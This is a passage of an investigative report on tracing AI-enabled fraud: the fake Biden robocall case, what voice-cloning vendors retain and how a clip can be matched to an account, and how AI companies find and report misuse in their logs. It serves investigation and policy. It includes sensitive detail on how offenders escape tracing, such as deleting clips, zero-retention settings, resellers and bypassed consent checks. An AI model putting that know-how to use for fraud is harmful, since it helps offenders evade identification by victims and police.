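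The magician received $150 in two transfers through Venmo, a payment app, both from Kramer's father. An investigator who started with the payment would have reached the father first. Kramer said in his interview that some of his canvassers have no bank accounts and that his father keeps track of the app payments to them. The FCC treats the $150 as a payment on Kramer's behalf and doesn't accuse his father of anything. It relies on a screenshot from the magician and Kramer's own statements, and doesn't cite Venmo records. It also doesn't cite any payment from Kramer to Voice Broadcasting, although the company presumably billed him.

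Kramer told investigators that he wanted a New Hampshire number because people are more likely to answer a local call. He then looked up the write-in committee's filing with the Federal Election Commission, which publishes federal campaign finances, and found the name and number of its treasurer, Sullivan. Anybody can read the filing, so it couldn't have identified Kramer. But his use of it helps to prove the harmful intent that makes spoofing illegal, because someone who has searched for a particular person's number can't easily claim to have picked it by accident, and Kramer himself called the choice deliberate.

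It is harder to establish whether Kramer was acting for someone else. He had worked for Dean Phillips, a congressman running against Biden in the primary. The Phillips campaign denied any involvement, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*. Kramer said that he had a separate contract to get Phillips on the ballot in New York and Pennsylvania, and that the campaign knew nothing about the calls. The FCC cites no document that contradicts him. But the companies' records could show only who gave them instructions, and for anything beyond that, investigators had mainly Kramer's word.

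### The voice vendor's logs and the reporters

The FCC cites two sources for its statement that the magician made the recording with software from ElevenLabs, a voice vendor. One is an analysis by Pindrop, a company that sells software for detecting synthetic voices, which concluded that ElevenLabs' speech engine had produced the audio. The other is an NBC News story based on an interview with the magician. The order cites no account record or generation log from ElevenLabs, and nothing the FCC published shows that the company identified the user from its logs.

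Pindrop's finding and the magician's account support each other well, because Pindrop analyzed the sound of the recording and the magician made it. But Pindrop could identify only the product. On 6 February the New Hampshire attorney general's office said it couldn't confirm press reports that the audio probably came from ElevenLabs. By then the traceback had already reached Life.

Investigators may have asked ElevenLabs for records and never cited them. Even a perfect log would have led them to the account of the magician who made the recording, and they would still have had to get Kramer's name from him or from his e-mails. The phone records led to Kramer, the client, because he had ordered the calls.

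Journalists were the first to name Kramer publicly, but investigators seem to have known about him already. In NBC's story of 23 February, the magician said Kramer had paid him to make the recording, and Kramer accepted responsibility three days later. Life's answer to the subpoena, which identified Kramer as the client, is dated 7 February, 16 days before the story. The FCC gives one date for the whole answer, though, so Life could have added his name in a later supplement.

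The reporters seem to have reached the magician before the investigators did. The earliest evidence from him that the FCC cites is his interview with them, and he answered a subpoena almost four weeks later. Their story may also have made the investigators' work much easier. Kramer had kept quiet for a month, and on the Monday after the calls he had sent the magician a link to a news article with the message "shhhhhhh". Six days after the magician went public, Kramer gave the FCC and the attorney general's office a recorded interview that lasted more than two hours. The orders rely on that interview for the script, the choice of number and the reason for the father's payment. The companies' records identified Kramer, but much of the evidence about what he intended comes from what he told investigators.

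### How many calls

The published figures for the number of calls differ, mostly because they count different things. Nomorobo first estimated between 5,000 and 25,000. Kramer recalled sending the message to 5,000 people. Life's answer gave 9,581, the figure the FCC uses for the whole campaign.

Lingo put 3,978 of the 9,581 calls on the public network, according to its own call records. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) proposed fining Lingo $2 million, or $1,000 for each of the 2,000 calls that FCC staff checked individually. Its introduction makes 2,000 sound like the total. The FCC calculated Kramer's $6 million fine in the same way. Staff checked 3,000 of the 9,581 calls, and the FCC doubled the usual $1,000 per call because it considered his conduct intentional and egregious. The FCC regularly penalises only a checked sample, since checking every call takes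 time and a sample of this size already produces a large fine.

On 15 May 2024, just before the FCC adopted the notice, Lingo reported that it had given an A attestation to 13,235 calls from Life that showed Sullivan's number, more than the 9,581 calls Life said it had placed in total. The FCC had no time to check the new figure and left it out of the calculation, and the August settlement's account of the facts uses the earlier figure of 3,978. The discrepancy remains unexplained. Lingo may have counted repeated attempts separately, or Life's total may have been too low. If 9,581 and 3,978 are both right, other carriers put the remaining 5,603 calls on the network, and the FCC names none of them.

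### Why Lingo gave the calls an A

By giving the fake Biden calls an A, Lingo asserted that it had originated them, that it knew its customer, Life, and that Life had the right to use the number. The first two claims were true, and Lingo named Life when the traceback reached it, so the wrong grade didn't hinder attribution. But Life had no right to use Sullivan's number, so the proper grade would have been a B.

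Lingo gave two explanations for signing Life's calls with an A. In a letter of 20 February it told the FCC that a switch, the equipment that routes calls, had done so "inadvertently". Five weeks later, answering a subpoena, it said its policy was to give an A automatically to calls from numbers it had issued itself. Lingo also gave an A to calls displaying other carriers' numbers if the customer had certified that it would identify its own clients and verify their right to the numbers. Life had certified this on a one-page tick-box form dated 2 July 2021, two days after the deadline for carriers to start signing calls.

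In May 2024 the FCC found that Lingo had relied on this form alone. The August 2024 settlement, in the FCC's *Order* (2024), adds two other grounds: Lingo's earlier research into Life and the pattern of Life's traffic over 16 years as a customer. That long relationship understandably reassured Lingo, and it may even have been good evidence that Life was an honest company. But none of the three grounds concerned Sullivan's number. Life couldn't have known in 2021 which number a client would ask for in 2024, and Lingo took no further step to check it.

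Lingo had a serious defence, however, because the technical standard lets a carrier establish a customer's right to a number "by business agreement", and Lingo had an agreement. FCC commissioner Nathan Simington thought Lingo had probably complied with industry standards, because the FCC had never required more. He voted for the notice but said it made new rules by punishing somebody under them. Commissioner Brendan Carr had a similar worry. The majority answered that a blanket form that shifts the whole duty to the customer can't verify anything.

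The majority has the better reading of what an A should mean. If a customer can vouch in advance for any number, other carriers learn nothing about the number from the grade. Simington was right, though, that a carrier reading the rules in 2023 couldn't have known how much checking was enough. Commsrisk's *US Experience Proves You Cannot Authenticate Calls Without Authenticating Customers First* compares the signature to a quality label on a box that nobody has opened, and complains that the FCC still didn't tell carriers what checks to make. The FCC's detailed proposal on vetting the companies that send carriers their calls came two years later. Kevin Rupy, who argued before Congress in 2026 for keeping those rules flexible, was one of Lingo's lawyers in this case.

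The FCC believes that proper checks would probably have exposed the hoax. That goes further than the evidence. A phone call to Sullivan would certainly have exposed it, but a carrier that didn't want to make such calls could have given the robocalls a B-level attestation instead. Other carriers would then have been somewhat more likely to block them or label them as suspicious, though nobody has shown how many of the 3,978 would have failed to get through.

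### Who paid, and who was liable

Lingo settled on 21 August 2024 for $1 million, half the proposed fine. It admitted only the facts about how it had graded the calls. In a statement quoted by Commsrisk, the company pointed out that the settlement contained no finding that it had broken a rule, and said it still believed it had complied. Lingo has to report to the FCC on its compliance for three years, and it may give an A only to calls that show a number it issued itself, according to the National Law Review. The penalty was for the attestations; the FCC didn't accuse Lingo of any part in the recording, and Lingo denied involvement.

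The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024. He had confirmed by e-mail that he received the proposed fine in May, but he never contested it, so the FCC imposed the full amount. He hasn't paid. The FCC can refer unpaid fines to the Justice Department to collect in court.

New Hampshire's prosecutors charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate, which could have brought decades in prison. In June 2025, a jury in Belknap County acquitted him on every count.

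The acquittal casts no doubt on the tracing, because Kramer admitted in court that he had arranged the calls. His lawyers disputed how the law applied. According to CBS News' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, they called the primary a meaningless straw poll that the voter-suppression law didn't cover, because the Democratic National Committee had taken away New Hampshire's traditional early place in the calendar and hadn't sanctioned the vote. They also denied that he had impersonated a candidate, since Biden hadn't put his name on the ballot and the recording never mentions it. Juries don't give reasons, so it isn't publicly known which argument succeeded, or whether the jurors simply believed Kramer's account of his motives.

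Kramer said he had wanted to warn the country about AI in campaigns, and he told the jury that he had planned the call as his one good deed of the year. The February 2024 interview gives this some support, because he said there that he had picked Sullivan's number knowing she would make a fuss. His account fits less well with his request that e-mails be deleted, the message telling the magician to keep quiet, and a month of silence that ended only after the magician had talked. Someone staging a public warning has to reveal it at some point, but the FCC found no sign that Kramer meant to, and it concluded that he hadn't wanted to get caught.

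The League of Women Voters and three New Hampshire voters had meanwhile sued Kramer and the three companies in federal court. All three voters had realised the call was fake and voted anyway. Both sides agreed to dismiss Lingo's part of the case in March 2025. Life and Voice Broadcasting settled in May 2025. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Consent Judgment* (2025) doesn't require them to pay damages, but they have to keep a signed statement for every number that a client wants to display, check automatically that the number belongs with that client, and have an employee listen to each recording before any calls go out.

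Those measures would have made the scheme harder for Kramer. He could have signed a false statement about Sullivan's number, but an employee would then have had to approve a recording that sounded like the President telling people not to vote. If the calls had still gone out, investigators would have had the false statement with Kramer's signature.

Kramer never responded to the suit, so the judges treated the plaintiffs' factual claims as true. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) explains why his acquittal didn't protect him. A prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil plaintiff only has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, and the plaintiffs were suing under different laws. The magistrate judge, who prepares recommendations for the judge in charge, calculated $2,500 for each voter under federal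 and state law and tripled it because Kramer had acted knowingly. She relied partly on the FCC's findings, which he hadn't contested either. Kramer was found liable in two of the three proceedings against him, and he defended himself only in the criminal trial, where he was acquitted.

On 21 November 2025 the court ordered Kramer to pay the three voters $22,500 in total and barred him from similar conduct anywhere in the country. According to Insurance Journal, he told reporters that he wouldn't pay, and that he hadn't responded to the suit because a jury had already acquitted him on 22 counts. But the court had recorded his failure to respond in August 2024, about ten months before the verdict. In December 2025 he was still refusing to pay either the voters or the FCC, and the plaintiffs' lawyers were considering how to make him pay.

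## What voice vendors record, and how a recording is matched to an account

Phone records were enough to find Kramer because every company on the path answered. If the trace of the roofing firm's call ends at a carrier that doesn't reply, the voicemail may be the best lead the detective has left. Whoever made it quite possibly used an account at a voice vendor. To identify that account, the detective has to find out which company's system produced the voice, and that company then has to find the clip among everything its customers have generated.

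### Which company to ask

Some vendors offer software that recognises their own output. Anyone can check a file with ElevenLabs' classifier, which the company said in August 2025 had 99% precision and 80% recall on unmodified audio. In the company's tests, 99 of every 100 clips the tool flagged came from ElevenLabs, but it missed a fifth of the ElevenLabs clips, so a negative result doesn't rule the company out. The tool would probably do worse on a voicemail, because the phone network compresses the audio and usually cuts off the higher frequencies. The company's current safety page gives no accuracy figures.

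The detective could also ask a firm such as Pindrop, which recognised ElevenLabs' speech engine in the fake Biden call. If nobody recognises the system, the detective may have no vendor to ask.

A positive result leaves a legal problem, because investigators normally have to identify a particular account and the detective has only a sound file. The vendor may be able to find the account only by searching all its customers' content. A warrant for that search would resemble a geofence warrant, which also begins without a suspect and asks a technology company whose phones were near a place at a certain time. But the vendor can search on its own initiative. ElevenLabs' *Privacy Policy* (2026) states that the company uses customers' inputs and outputs to find and stop unlawful activity, so a fraud report from the police gives it a reason to look.

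### Finding the clip

ElevenLabs doesn't explain in its policies how it matches a clip to an account, but the records that vendors keep would allow several methods.

If the vendor has kept the audio, or at least fingerprints of it, it can compare the voicemail with its stored clips. A fingerprint is a short string of numbers describing how the sound changes from moment to moment. Software computes one for each clip and one for the voicemail, then looks for the clips whose fingerprints are closest to the voicemail's. Because the phone network has altered the voicemail, the software has to accept near matches, and a looser test lets through more unrelated clips.

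Searching the text takes less computing than searching the audio, because a 30-second message contains about 75 words, which take up roughly a thousandth of the space of the recording. The detective supplies a transcript, and the vendor looks for an account that was used to type those words. This fails if the offender didn't type anything, as with a voice changer, which converts speech into another voice. The log may then hold the original and converted recordings but no script.

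A watermark is a hidden signal that the vendor adds to the sound so that software can recognise it later. A simple one only marks the clip as the vendor's. A longer one could carry an account code, which would let the vendor look up the customer without having kept any audio or text. A 32-bit code has about 4.3 billion values, enough for every account. But a bad phone line can corrupt the code, so the vendor has to add spare bits to catch errors, or one misread bit could turn the offender's code into another customer's. In August 2025 ElevenLabs called watermarks essential, but didn't say that its own audio carries one. Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* reports that the company does use signed metadata, a tamper-evident note inside the file about where the audio came from. That can help with a file posted online, but the metadata is lost when a caller plays the file down the phone.

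The cloned voice may be easier to look for than the clip. To clone the roofer's voice, the offender had to give the vendor a sample of the roofer's speech, and the vendor has to store the clone to generate speech with it. According to ElevenLabs' *Zero Retention Mode (Enterprise)*, this is why even customers who have switched off logging can't do so for cloning. The roofer could therefore record a new sample for the vendor to compare with its stored voices, unless the offender had already deleted the clone.

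### A search of 50 million clips

Suppose a vendor has 50 million stored clips, and its audio search wrongly matches an unrelated clip once in every 10 million comparisons. Searching all the clips for one recording would then produce about five false matches. If the offender's clip is in the store and the search finds it, the detective has about six candidates, one of them right. If the offender used a different company or deleted the clip, the detective has about five candidates, all of them innocent customers. The detective can't tell from the list of matches which of these has happened.

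Searching only the days just before the call greatly reduces false matches. Suppose the 50 million clips were made over 100 days, at 500,000 a day. The offender must have made the clip before the call at 14:52 on 6 March, and probably not long before, since the magician in the New Hampshire case needed no more than 76 minutes. The three days before the call contain 1.5 million clips, which lowers the expected number of false matches to 0.15. About one such search in seven would still turn up an innocent customer. A three-day window would miss an offender who prepared the clip a week ahead, but each extra day searched adds 0.05 expected false matches.

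The exact script is a better filter. The vendor can read the text behind each candidate clip, and an unrelated clip that happens to sound similar won't contain a request to send $38,500 to a new supplier before the weekend. If the vendor still has the text, it hardly needs the time window. But criminals reuse scripts, so two accounts might contain nearly the same message, and the vendor should check the amount and the names before choosing one.

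### What the vendors keep

Once the vendor has the right entry, it can look up the customer. Besides the name and contact details, ElevenLabs collects the IP address, device identifiers and phone carrier. If customers sign in with another company's account, ElevenLabs also receives their e-mail address and username, and the detective can also ask that company for records. A payment processor collects the card details under its own privacy policy, so the detective may need a separate subpoena.

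ElevenLabs says it keeps personal information for as long as it needs it, with no fixed period for text and audio. It keeps data derived from a voice for no more than three years after the customer last uses the service, unless the law requires or allows longer. It may delete the data sooner.

By default the company keeps a history of what each customer has generated, but customers can delete a clip at any time, which immediately removes its text and audio from the database. Moderation and debugging logs may still contain information about the clip, and backups last up to 30 days. Deleting the whole account also removes the request history. If the offender in the roofing case deleted everything on the day of the call, the last backup would expire around 5 April. The bookkeeper discovered the fraud on 9 March, so the detective would have less than four weeks to work out which vendor to ask.

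Some large customers can have ElevenLabs delete most of their text and audio as soon as it has answered a request. This setting, called Zero Retention Mode, is intended mainly for healthcare and banking. It also restricts logging of the account's e-mail address, but a usage record still shows that somebody made a request. The mode covers only requests sent through the company's API, the interface for other programs, and not those made on its website. ElevenLabs can refuse it to customers whose use it considers high-risk, and a fraudster with an ordinary subscription is unlikely to get it.

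A fraudster might more easily use another company's app that runs on ElevenLabs' technology. ElevenLabs' privacy policy doesn't cover that app's users, whose data is governed by ElevenLabs' contract with the app's owner. The log could then lead only to the owner, much as a traceback can lead to a reseller, and the detective would have to ask the owner which user made the clip.

The fullest records come from voice agents, programs that hold a whole conversation by phone or online. According to ElevenLabs' *Retention*, the company keeps transcripts and recordings of both sides for two years by default. With that setting, a scam run through a voice agent would leave a recording of every victim. But the customer can change the period to any number of days, including zero, and a careful fraudster would presumably shorten it.

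Other vendors keep much less. OpenAI, which also sells synthetic speech, says it keeps API abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, unless the law or a safety concern requires longer. It can approve customers to have their content excluded from these logs. Customers of the French company Mistral can generate speech with no data retention, according to Mistral's *Zero data retention*. Retention varies widely among smaller vendors, as Audixa's *My Generations* and LeanVox's *Privacy Policy* (2026) illustrate.

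| Vendor | What it keeps by default | What a search could use |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Text, audio and cloned voices, until the customer deletes them or the company no longer needs them | Audio, script or voice |
| OpenAI (API) | Abuse-monitoring logs, for up to 30 days | Whatever content the logs hold, for a month |
| Audixa | Audio for 7 days; the text and the choice of voice for longer | Script only, after the first week |
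| LeanVox | Time, number of characters, voice, language and cost of each request; audio only temporarily | Time and length, which can support a match but hardly find one |

A LeanVox entry might show that an account requested 452 characters at 13:10 on 6 March. If the roofing voicemail is also 452 characters long, the match helps, but many other customers' messages will be about as long. LeanVox asks for only an e-mail address and a password at registration, so even the right account might reveal little about its owner.

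In 2023, after people had used ElevenLabs' tool to fake recordings of celebrities saying offensive things, the company said it had always been able to trace any clip to a specific user, according to PC Gamer's *AI company promises changes*. But it also said the abuse had come from free anonymous accounts, so a trace would have led to an account with no name attached. In response, it restricted the tool to paying customers. In April 2024 its co-founder Mati Staniszewski told Fortune (2024) that all ElevenLabs content could be traced to a specific account. Under the company's deletion rules, that can't stay true of every clip indefinitely unless it keeps more in its moderation logs than it describes or hides an account code in the audio.

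### What they give to police

ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026) allows the company to preserve or disclose information, or report it to the police, where the law requires it or where the company sees a serious risk of offline harm. Its privacy policy also allows disclosure more broadly, to find, stop or report illegal activity. ElevenLabs says on its safety page that it refers criminal activity to law enforcement, but it doesn't say how often. Police in the European Union can send requests in English or Polish to its Polish subsidiary, and some foreign requests may have to go through mutual legal assistance.

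Hardly anybody seems to request these records. In June 2026 the company added a sentence to its safety policy disclosing that it had received five government requests for information worldwide in 2025, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies. OpenAI received 224 requests for account data in the second half of 2025. OpenAI has far more users, and chat logs are useful in many kinds of case, but five is still very few for a company with millions of customers and a product so well suited to impersonation.

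### What customers had to prove

A log's usefulness depends on the identity attached to it. *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* summarises a test of six voice-cloning services that the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports published in March 2025. The researchers tried to clone a staff member's voice from existing recordings, as an impostor would, and looked at whether each service checked that the speaker had consented and what it asked of the customer.

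| Service | Check on the speaker's consent | What the customer had to provide |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Tick a box | $5 |
| Resemble AI | Record the voice live | $1 |
| Descript | Read out and record a consent statement | Name and e-mail address |
| LOVO, PlayHT, Speechify | Tick a box | Name and e-mail address |

NBC Miami reported the payments, and Thomas Claburn of the Register reported the sign-up requirements. The researchers got past Resemble AI's check by playing a recording from a computer. Descript's check was the best, but IT Brew (2025) reports that it was easy to bypass. NBC Miami points out that an impostor could fake the consent statement with a clone from another service, so Descript's safeguard also depended on other companies' safeguards.

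Consumer Reports mainly tested whether the services prevented misuse, and they rank differently on how easily a customer can be traced. Descript made cloning hardest but accepted a name and an e-mail address, both of which a customer can easily invent. ElevenLabs let anyone clone a voice after ticking a box but charged $5, which normally leaves a payment record that a detective can follow to a bank. The card may be stolen or prepaid, but even then the bank or the shop that sold it may have useful information. Consumer Reports recommended consent checks and also wanted companies to collect card details, verify their customers and watermark their audio, according to Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning*.

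Most of the safeguards on ElevenLabs' later safety pages were not new. By August 2025 the company limited cloning to customers who had verified their accounts with billing details, continuing a policy it announced in 2023. It now says that it vets customers at sign-up, and its current privacy policy allows it to ask for an identity document or proof of address. It blocks clones of celebrities and other high-risk voices, but that probably doesn't protect someone like the owner of a roofing firm in Ohio. It requires a technical check of the voice for its professional cloning tool, but lists no such requirement for instant cloning.

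### Senator Hassan's letters

A year after the test, Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote about scams to the voice-cloning companies ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and VEED. Consumer Reports had tested the first three. In the letters, which the Joint Economic Committee (2026) published on 16 April, Hassan cites Consumer Reports' finding that most of the companies it tested did little to learn who their customers were. Congress is considering new laws against scams, and letters like these can signal where lawmakers may act, according to Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026).

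Hassan asked ElevenLabs how many users it had banned for scams, how it stopped them from coming back, and when it reported them to the police. She also asked whether it watermarks its audio and, if so, whether it tells the police more about a clip's origin than it tells the public. With an answer to that last question, a detective would know whether a clip alone is enough to start from. She didn't ask how long the company keeps its generation logs, or whether investigators can still recover a clip after a customer deletes it.

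Neither Hassan nor the companies appear to have published any replies. A letter from a senator in the minority party doesn't oblige a company to answer. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, has since made a complaint about Speechify, so some of the same questions may come up again.

### Why no public case turns on a vendor's log

There seems to be no public case in which a voice vendor's records are known to have helped name a suspect. The closest is the case of the fake Biden calls. On 27 January 2024, six days after the calls, Fortune (2024) cited an unnamed person familiar with the matter in reporting that ElevenLabs had suspended the creator's account after the deepfake was traced to the company. This was before anyone had identified Kramer through the phone companies' answers, so a vendor can evidently find the account behind a recording within days. But ten days later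 the state attorney general's office still couldn't confirm ElevenLabs' role, so the office had probably not received the account details.

Secrecy may hide some cases, since courts often seal warrants while an investigation continues and prosecutors don't have to describe every lead in a charging document. But ElevenLabs received only five requests in 2025, which can't account for many hidden prosecutions. The company may have volunteered information in other cases, and some of its rivals may get more requests, but it's more likely that the police rarely ask vendors for records.

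Investigators often have nothing to ask a vendor about, because most scam calls leave no recording. Without one, the vendor has no clip to compare and no script to search for. Hassan's letter mentions a New York man who went to prison for taking about $20,000 from three New Hampshire families in a "grandparent scam", in which callers pretend that a relative is in jail. The victims said the callers had used AI to imitate their relatives' voices. The letter doesn't mention a recording or a vendor, or explain how investigators found him. Live voice conversion makes tracing harder still, because the offender talks to the victim directly and needs no clip made in advance.

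Other evidence is also usually quicker to trace than the voice. A bank can tell a detective whose account received the stolen money, while tracing the voice means first working out which of many companies generated it. That work would be wasted if the vendor's account was under a false name.

A vendor's log is probably most useful once investigators have a suspect. They can give the vendor an e-mail address or a card number, and it can look up one account instead of comparing 50 million clips. If the detective traced the roofing firm's $38,500 to somebody with a voice subscription, a warrant might produce the script, the owner's cloned voice and the minute the account generated the message.

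## What chatbot and image companies find in their own logs, and what they hand over

A voice vendor's log is hard to use because the police must first work out which vendor to ask. AI providers, the companies that run chatbots, image generators and other AI models online, search their own logs for misuse without waiting for the police. OpenAI and Anthropic publish some of what they find a few times a year.

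### From a flagged request to a banned account

Microsoft has described its procedure in unusual detail because it had to explain it to a court. Its Azure OpenAI Service gives businesses access to OpenAI's models. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), software checks prompts and outputs for harmful content and grades its severity. Other software looks at how often, and how seriously, each customer triggers the first check. Authorised employees can then use the request's ID to open only the flagged material. If they confirm the abuse, Microsoft usually e-mails the customer and allows a chance to explain, though it may cut off severe or repeat offenders.

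For its monitoring, Microsoft stores prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, filed by customer. Some customers with sensitive data can get approval to turn the monitoring off, and Microsoft then stores neither.

An offender rarely relies on one account, so investigators look for others with the same payment card, device or login IP address, or with the same long instruction pasted in. Two accounts that share a card are probably connected, even if the card is stolen, but a shared IP address may mean only that both users subscribe to the same relay service. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a new account whose logins came through the same relay servers as those of a group of accounts the company had already banned.

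That account, which had a randomly generated e-mail address, belonged to a reseller. More than a dozen unrelated customers used it to exchange tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. A subpoena for the subscriber record would have led to the reseller at best.

Once investigators have grouped the accounts, the company can ban them, warn other companies or go to the police. Bans are quick but may not last. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that supplied its models to researchers in countries it doesn't serve. The operator returned within days and within weeks was using subscriptions registered to new identities.

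### A scam compound and a dating-app studio

OpenAI began investigating one scam network after a lead from WhatsApp, according to the company's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). The users ran romance, investment and gambling scams, and some posed as police officers demanding fines. They used ChatGPT to write and translate messages to victims and to generate pictures of forged passports and legal notices.

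They also used it to draft staff announcements and keep records of workers' debts, salary deductions and disciplinary fines. They made advertisements for "chatter" jobs in Poipet, a Cambodian border town, that promised flights, meals and visas. OpenAI concluded that the network very likely originated in Cambodia and was likely operating in or around Poipet. It doesn't list its evidence for the location, but the advertisements are an obvious candidate, and news reports had already linked the town to scam compounds.

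OpenAI banned the accounts and passed technical leads to other companies and the authorities, but it did not name anyone. It estimated from the scammers' messages that they may have dealt with hundreds of targets. Some chats mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI couldn't verify this.

Identifying the account users might not have shown who was responsible for the scams. Some conversations referred to apparent detention and escape attempts, and OpenAI warns that people who conduct scams can themselves be trafficking victims. IP login logs might therefore lead to someone working under duress and not to a compound's boss, who may never have opened a ChatGPT account.

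Anthropic's main fraud case in 2026 involved an app studio in China that used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them, while advertising the apps as fully human. Over two weeks in April, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 invented personas talking to at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in that time, an average of up to 94 per person. Users bought coins in the app to pay for more messages. About one profile in four belonged to a real person, whom the studio paid to make video calls and follow users on social media so that the apps seemed genuine.

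Anthropic couldn't have recognised the scheme from a single chat, because the studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app. But Anthropic also saw the developers' documentation, which described a feature that switched on only during app store reviews. The studio could also hide its outside payment system during a review. Anthropic doesn't explain how it got the documentation, but developers who write software with Claude normally give it their project files, which then become part of the logs.

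Anthropic labeled the operation GTG-15001 and published the names of the apps and some of their web domains, but didn't name the studio or anyone who worked there. It probably knows more than it published, because some of the accounts it banned belonged to the studio's employees. It gave Apple and Google the studio's publisher identities in their app stores, which could be a better lead than any prompt because an app store has its own records of who publishes an app. It also alerted other AI companies, whose models the studio had used to edit pictures and suggest replies. Its account of the case doesn't mention a referral to the police, though the report says Anthropic shares intelligence with authorities where appropriate.

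In most of the other published fraud cases, companies also trace the activity only to a group or a country. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) places several networks "likely" in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency run from Cambodia that targeted young men in Indonesia. Other accounts in that report posed as law firms and US officials, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). In 2025 Anthropic found a bot on the messaging app Telegram that wrote dating-app messages for other scammers. The account behind such a bot leads to the bot's owner, and only the owner might know who the scammers were.

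One of Anthropic's 2026 cases came closer to identifying a person. A French-speaking operator, whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the extortion group ShinyHunters, ran an online shop for stolen payment-card records at a web address that imitated the French national police's. The operator left behind the address of a server rented from Amazon and the access codes for several Telegram bots. Investigators could ask Amazon who paid for the server. Anthropic published three aliases but no real name.

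### What outsiders can check

Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases for its report and that they aren't typical. The report therefore doesn't show how often a company traces an account to a real person or goes to the police. A case that Anthropic quietly referred to prosecutors might never appear in it.

Outsiders can check some details, such as whether the dating apps existed. But the studio's location, the number of users and the links between accounts all rest on logs that only Anthropic has. OpenAI's "very likely" attribution to Cambodia may well be right, but such judgments are seldom tested because they hardly ever lead to a trial where a defendant could dispute them.

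Each company also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that offenders seldom keep to one platform and may use different AI models for different tasks. The dating-app studio also spread its work across companies. Anthropic had logs of the conversations, but the logs of the pictures and suggested replies were with other companies, and the payments went through processors outside the app stores.

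Companies have good reasons to leave out names, since they could seriously harm someone they wrongly identify, or may warn a suspect before the police act. But the public then has to take the rest of the attribution largely on trust.

### Storm-2139: Microsoft goes to court

Microsoft published names in a case where its own account records had led to the wrong people. In late July 2024, it discovered that somebody was using its customers' API keys to make prohibited images. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request to identify the customer. Microsoft traced the keys to legitimate customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Thieves had stolen the keys, at least some of them from public places where customers had accidentally exposed them, but Microsoft doesn't know how they got all of them.

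The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, was selling access to Microsoft's service. A buyer's request went first to the group's server, which added a stolen key and passed the request on to Microsoft. Microsoft's logs therefore identified the customer whose key had been stolen instead of the buyer. The images came with metadata identifying Microsoft's service as their source, but the group's software could remove it. Buyers made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities.

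Since the account records led only to victims, Microsoft pursued the people who ran the websites, servers and software. In December 2024 it sued ten defendants it could not name, listed as "John Does", in a federal court in Virginia. Microsoft could then identify them only by the websites and tools they used, CyberScoop reports.

The lawsuit gave Microsoft two powers that it lacked when investigating its own logs. The court let it seize a website that the group depended on. Microsoft could also use discovery, the procedure by which a party to a lawsuit can demand evidence, including from companies outside the case. Microsoft says it identified defendants through "investigation and discovery", but doesn't say which records identified which defendants. The group had used Amazon's servers, the internet company Cloudflare and several code-hosting websites, so any of these might have had useful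 account records.

The seizure also produced evidence that Microsoft hadn't demanded. After the court unsealed the case in January 2025, members speculated about the John Does' identities in online channels that Microsoft was monitoring. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reproduces a post claiming that a member known as "Fiz" had leaked a real first name on code-sharing sites, followed by a link to a LinkedIn profile. Several suspected members also e-mailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame others. Such tips are weak evidence alone, because the senders had reason to shift the blame and anybody can link to a stranger's profile. They become useful when an account record confirms them, but Microsoft hasn't published how it checked these tips.

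In February 2025 Microsoft asked to replace four of the placeholders and aliases in its civil complaint with real names. Its claims against the four people were allegations, and they had not been convicted of anything. The amended complaint shows how far Microsoft had got in identifying each person it described.

| What Microsoft had established | People | What Microsoft alleges they did |
|---|---|---|
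| Full name | 4, apparently living in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam | Ran or supplied the software, servers and stolen keys |
| Identity known but withheld | 1, in Illinois | Had access to the software that relayed requests |
| Alias and country | 1, apparently in Austria | Was linked to a website that the service ran on |
| Alias only | 4 | Made harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities |
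| Country only | 3, apparently in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark | Used the service, apparently without making prohibited images |

The four people accused of making the sexual images are the ones Microsoft knew only by alias. This is probably because the operators left records with several companies when they rented servers and published code, while the buyers only had to connect to the group's server. That server logged the buyers' prompts, so investigators who obtained its data might learn more about them.

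Microsoft dropped its claims against the person in Illinois because a criminal prosecution might follow, but kept the right to sue again. It said it had also identified somebody in Florida, whose name it withheld for the same reason, and was preparing to refer the case to law enforcement in the United States and abroad. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its cases through June 2026, records the seizure but no arrest or judgment in this case. The list includes arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt from two other cases, so Microsoft would probably have mentioned an arrest here if it knew of one.

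A lawsuit has advantages over a threat report because its allegations are public and specific, and the accused can answer them in court if they are willing to appear before an American judge. But it is expensive. Microsoft says its staff and outside lawyers spent months on the investigation and response. Microsoft also had a strong claim, because the group had broken into its service with stolen keys and used it without paying. OpenAI and Anthropic would have a weaker claim against a scammer who opened an account in the usual way and mainly harmed someone else.

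### A warrant that began with a prompt

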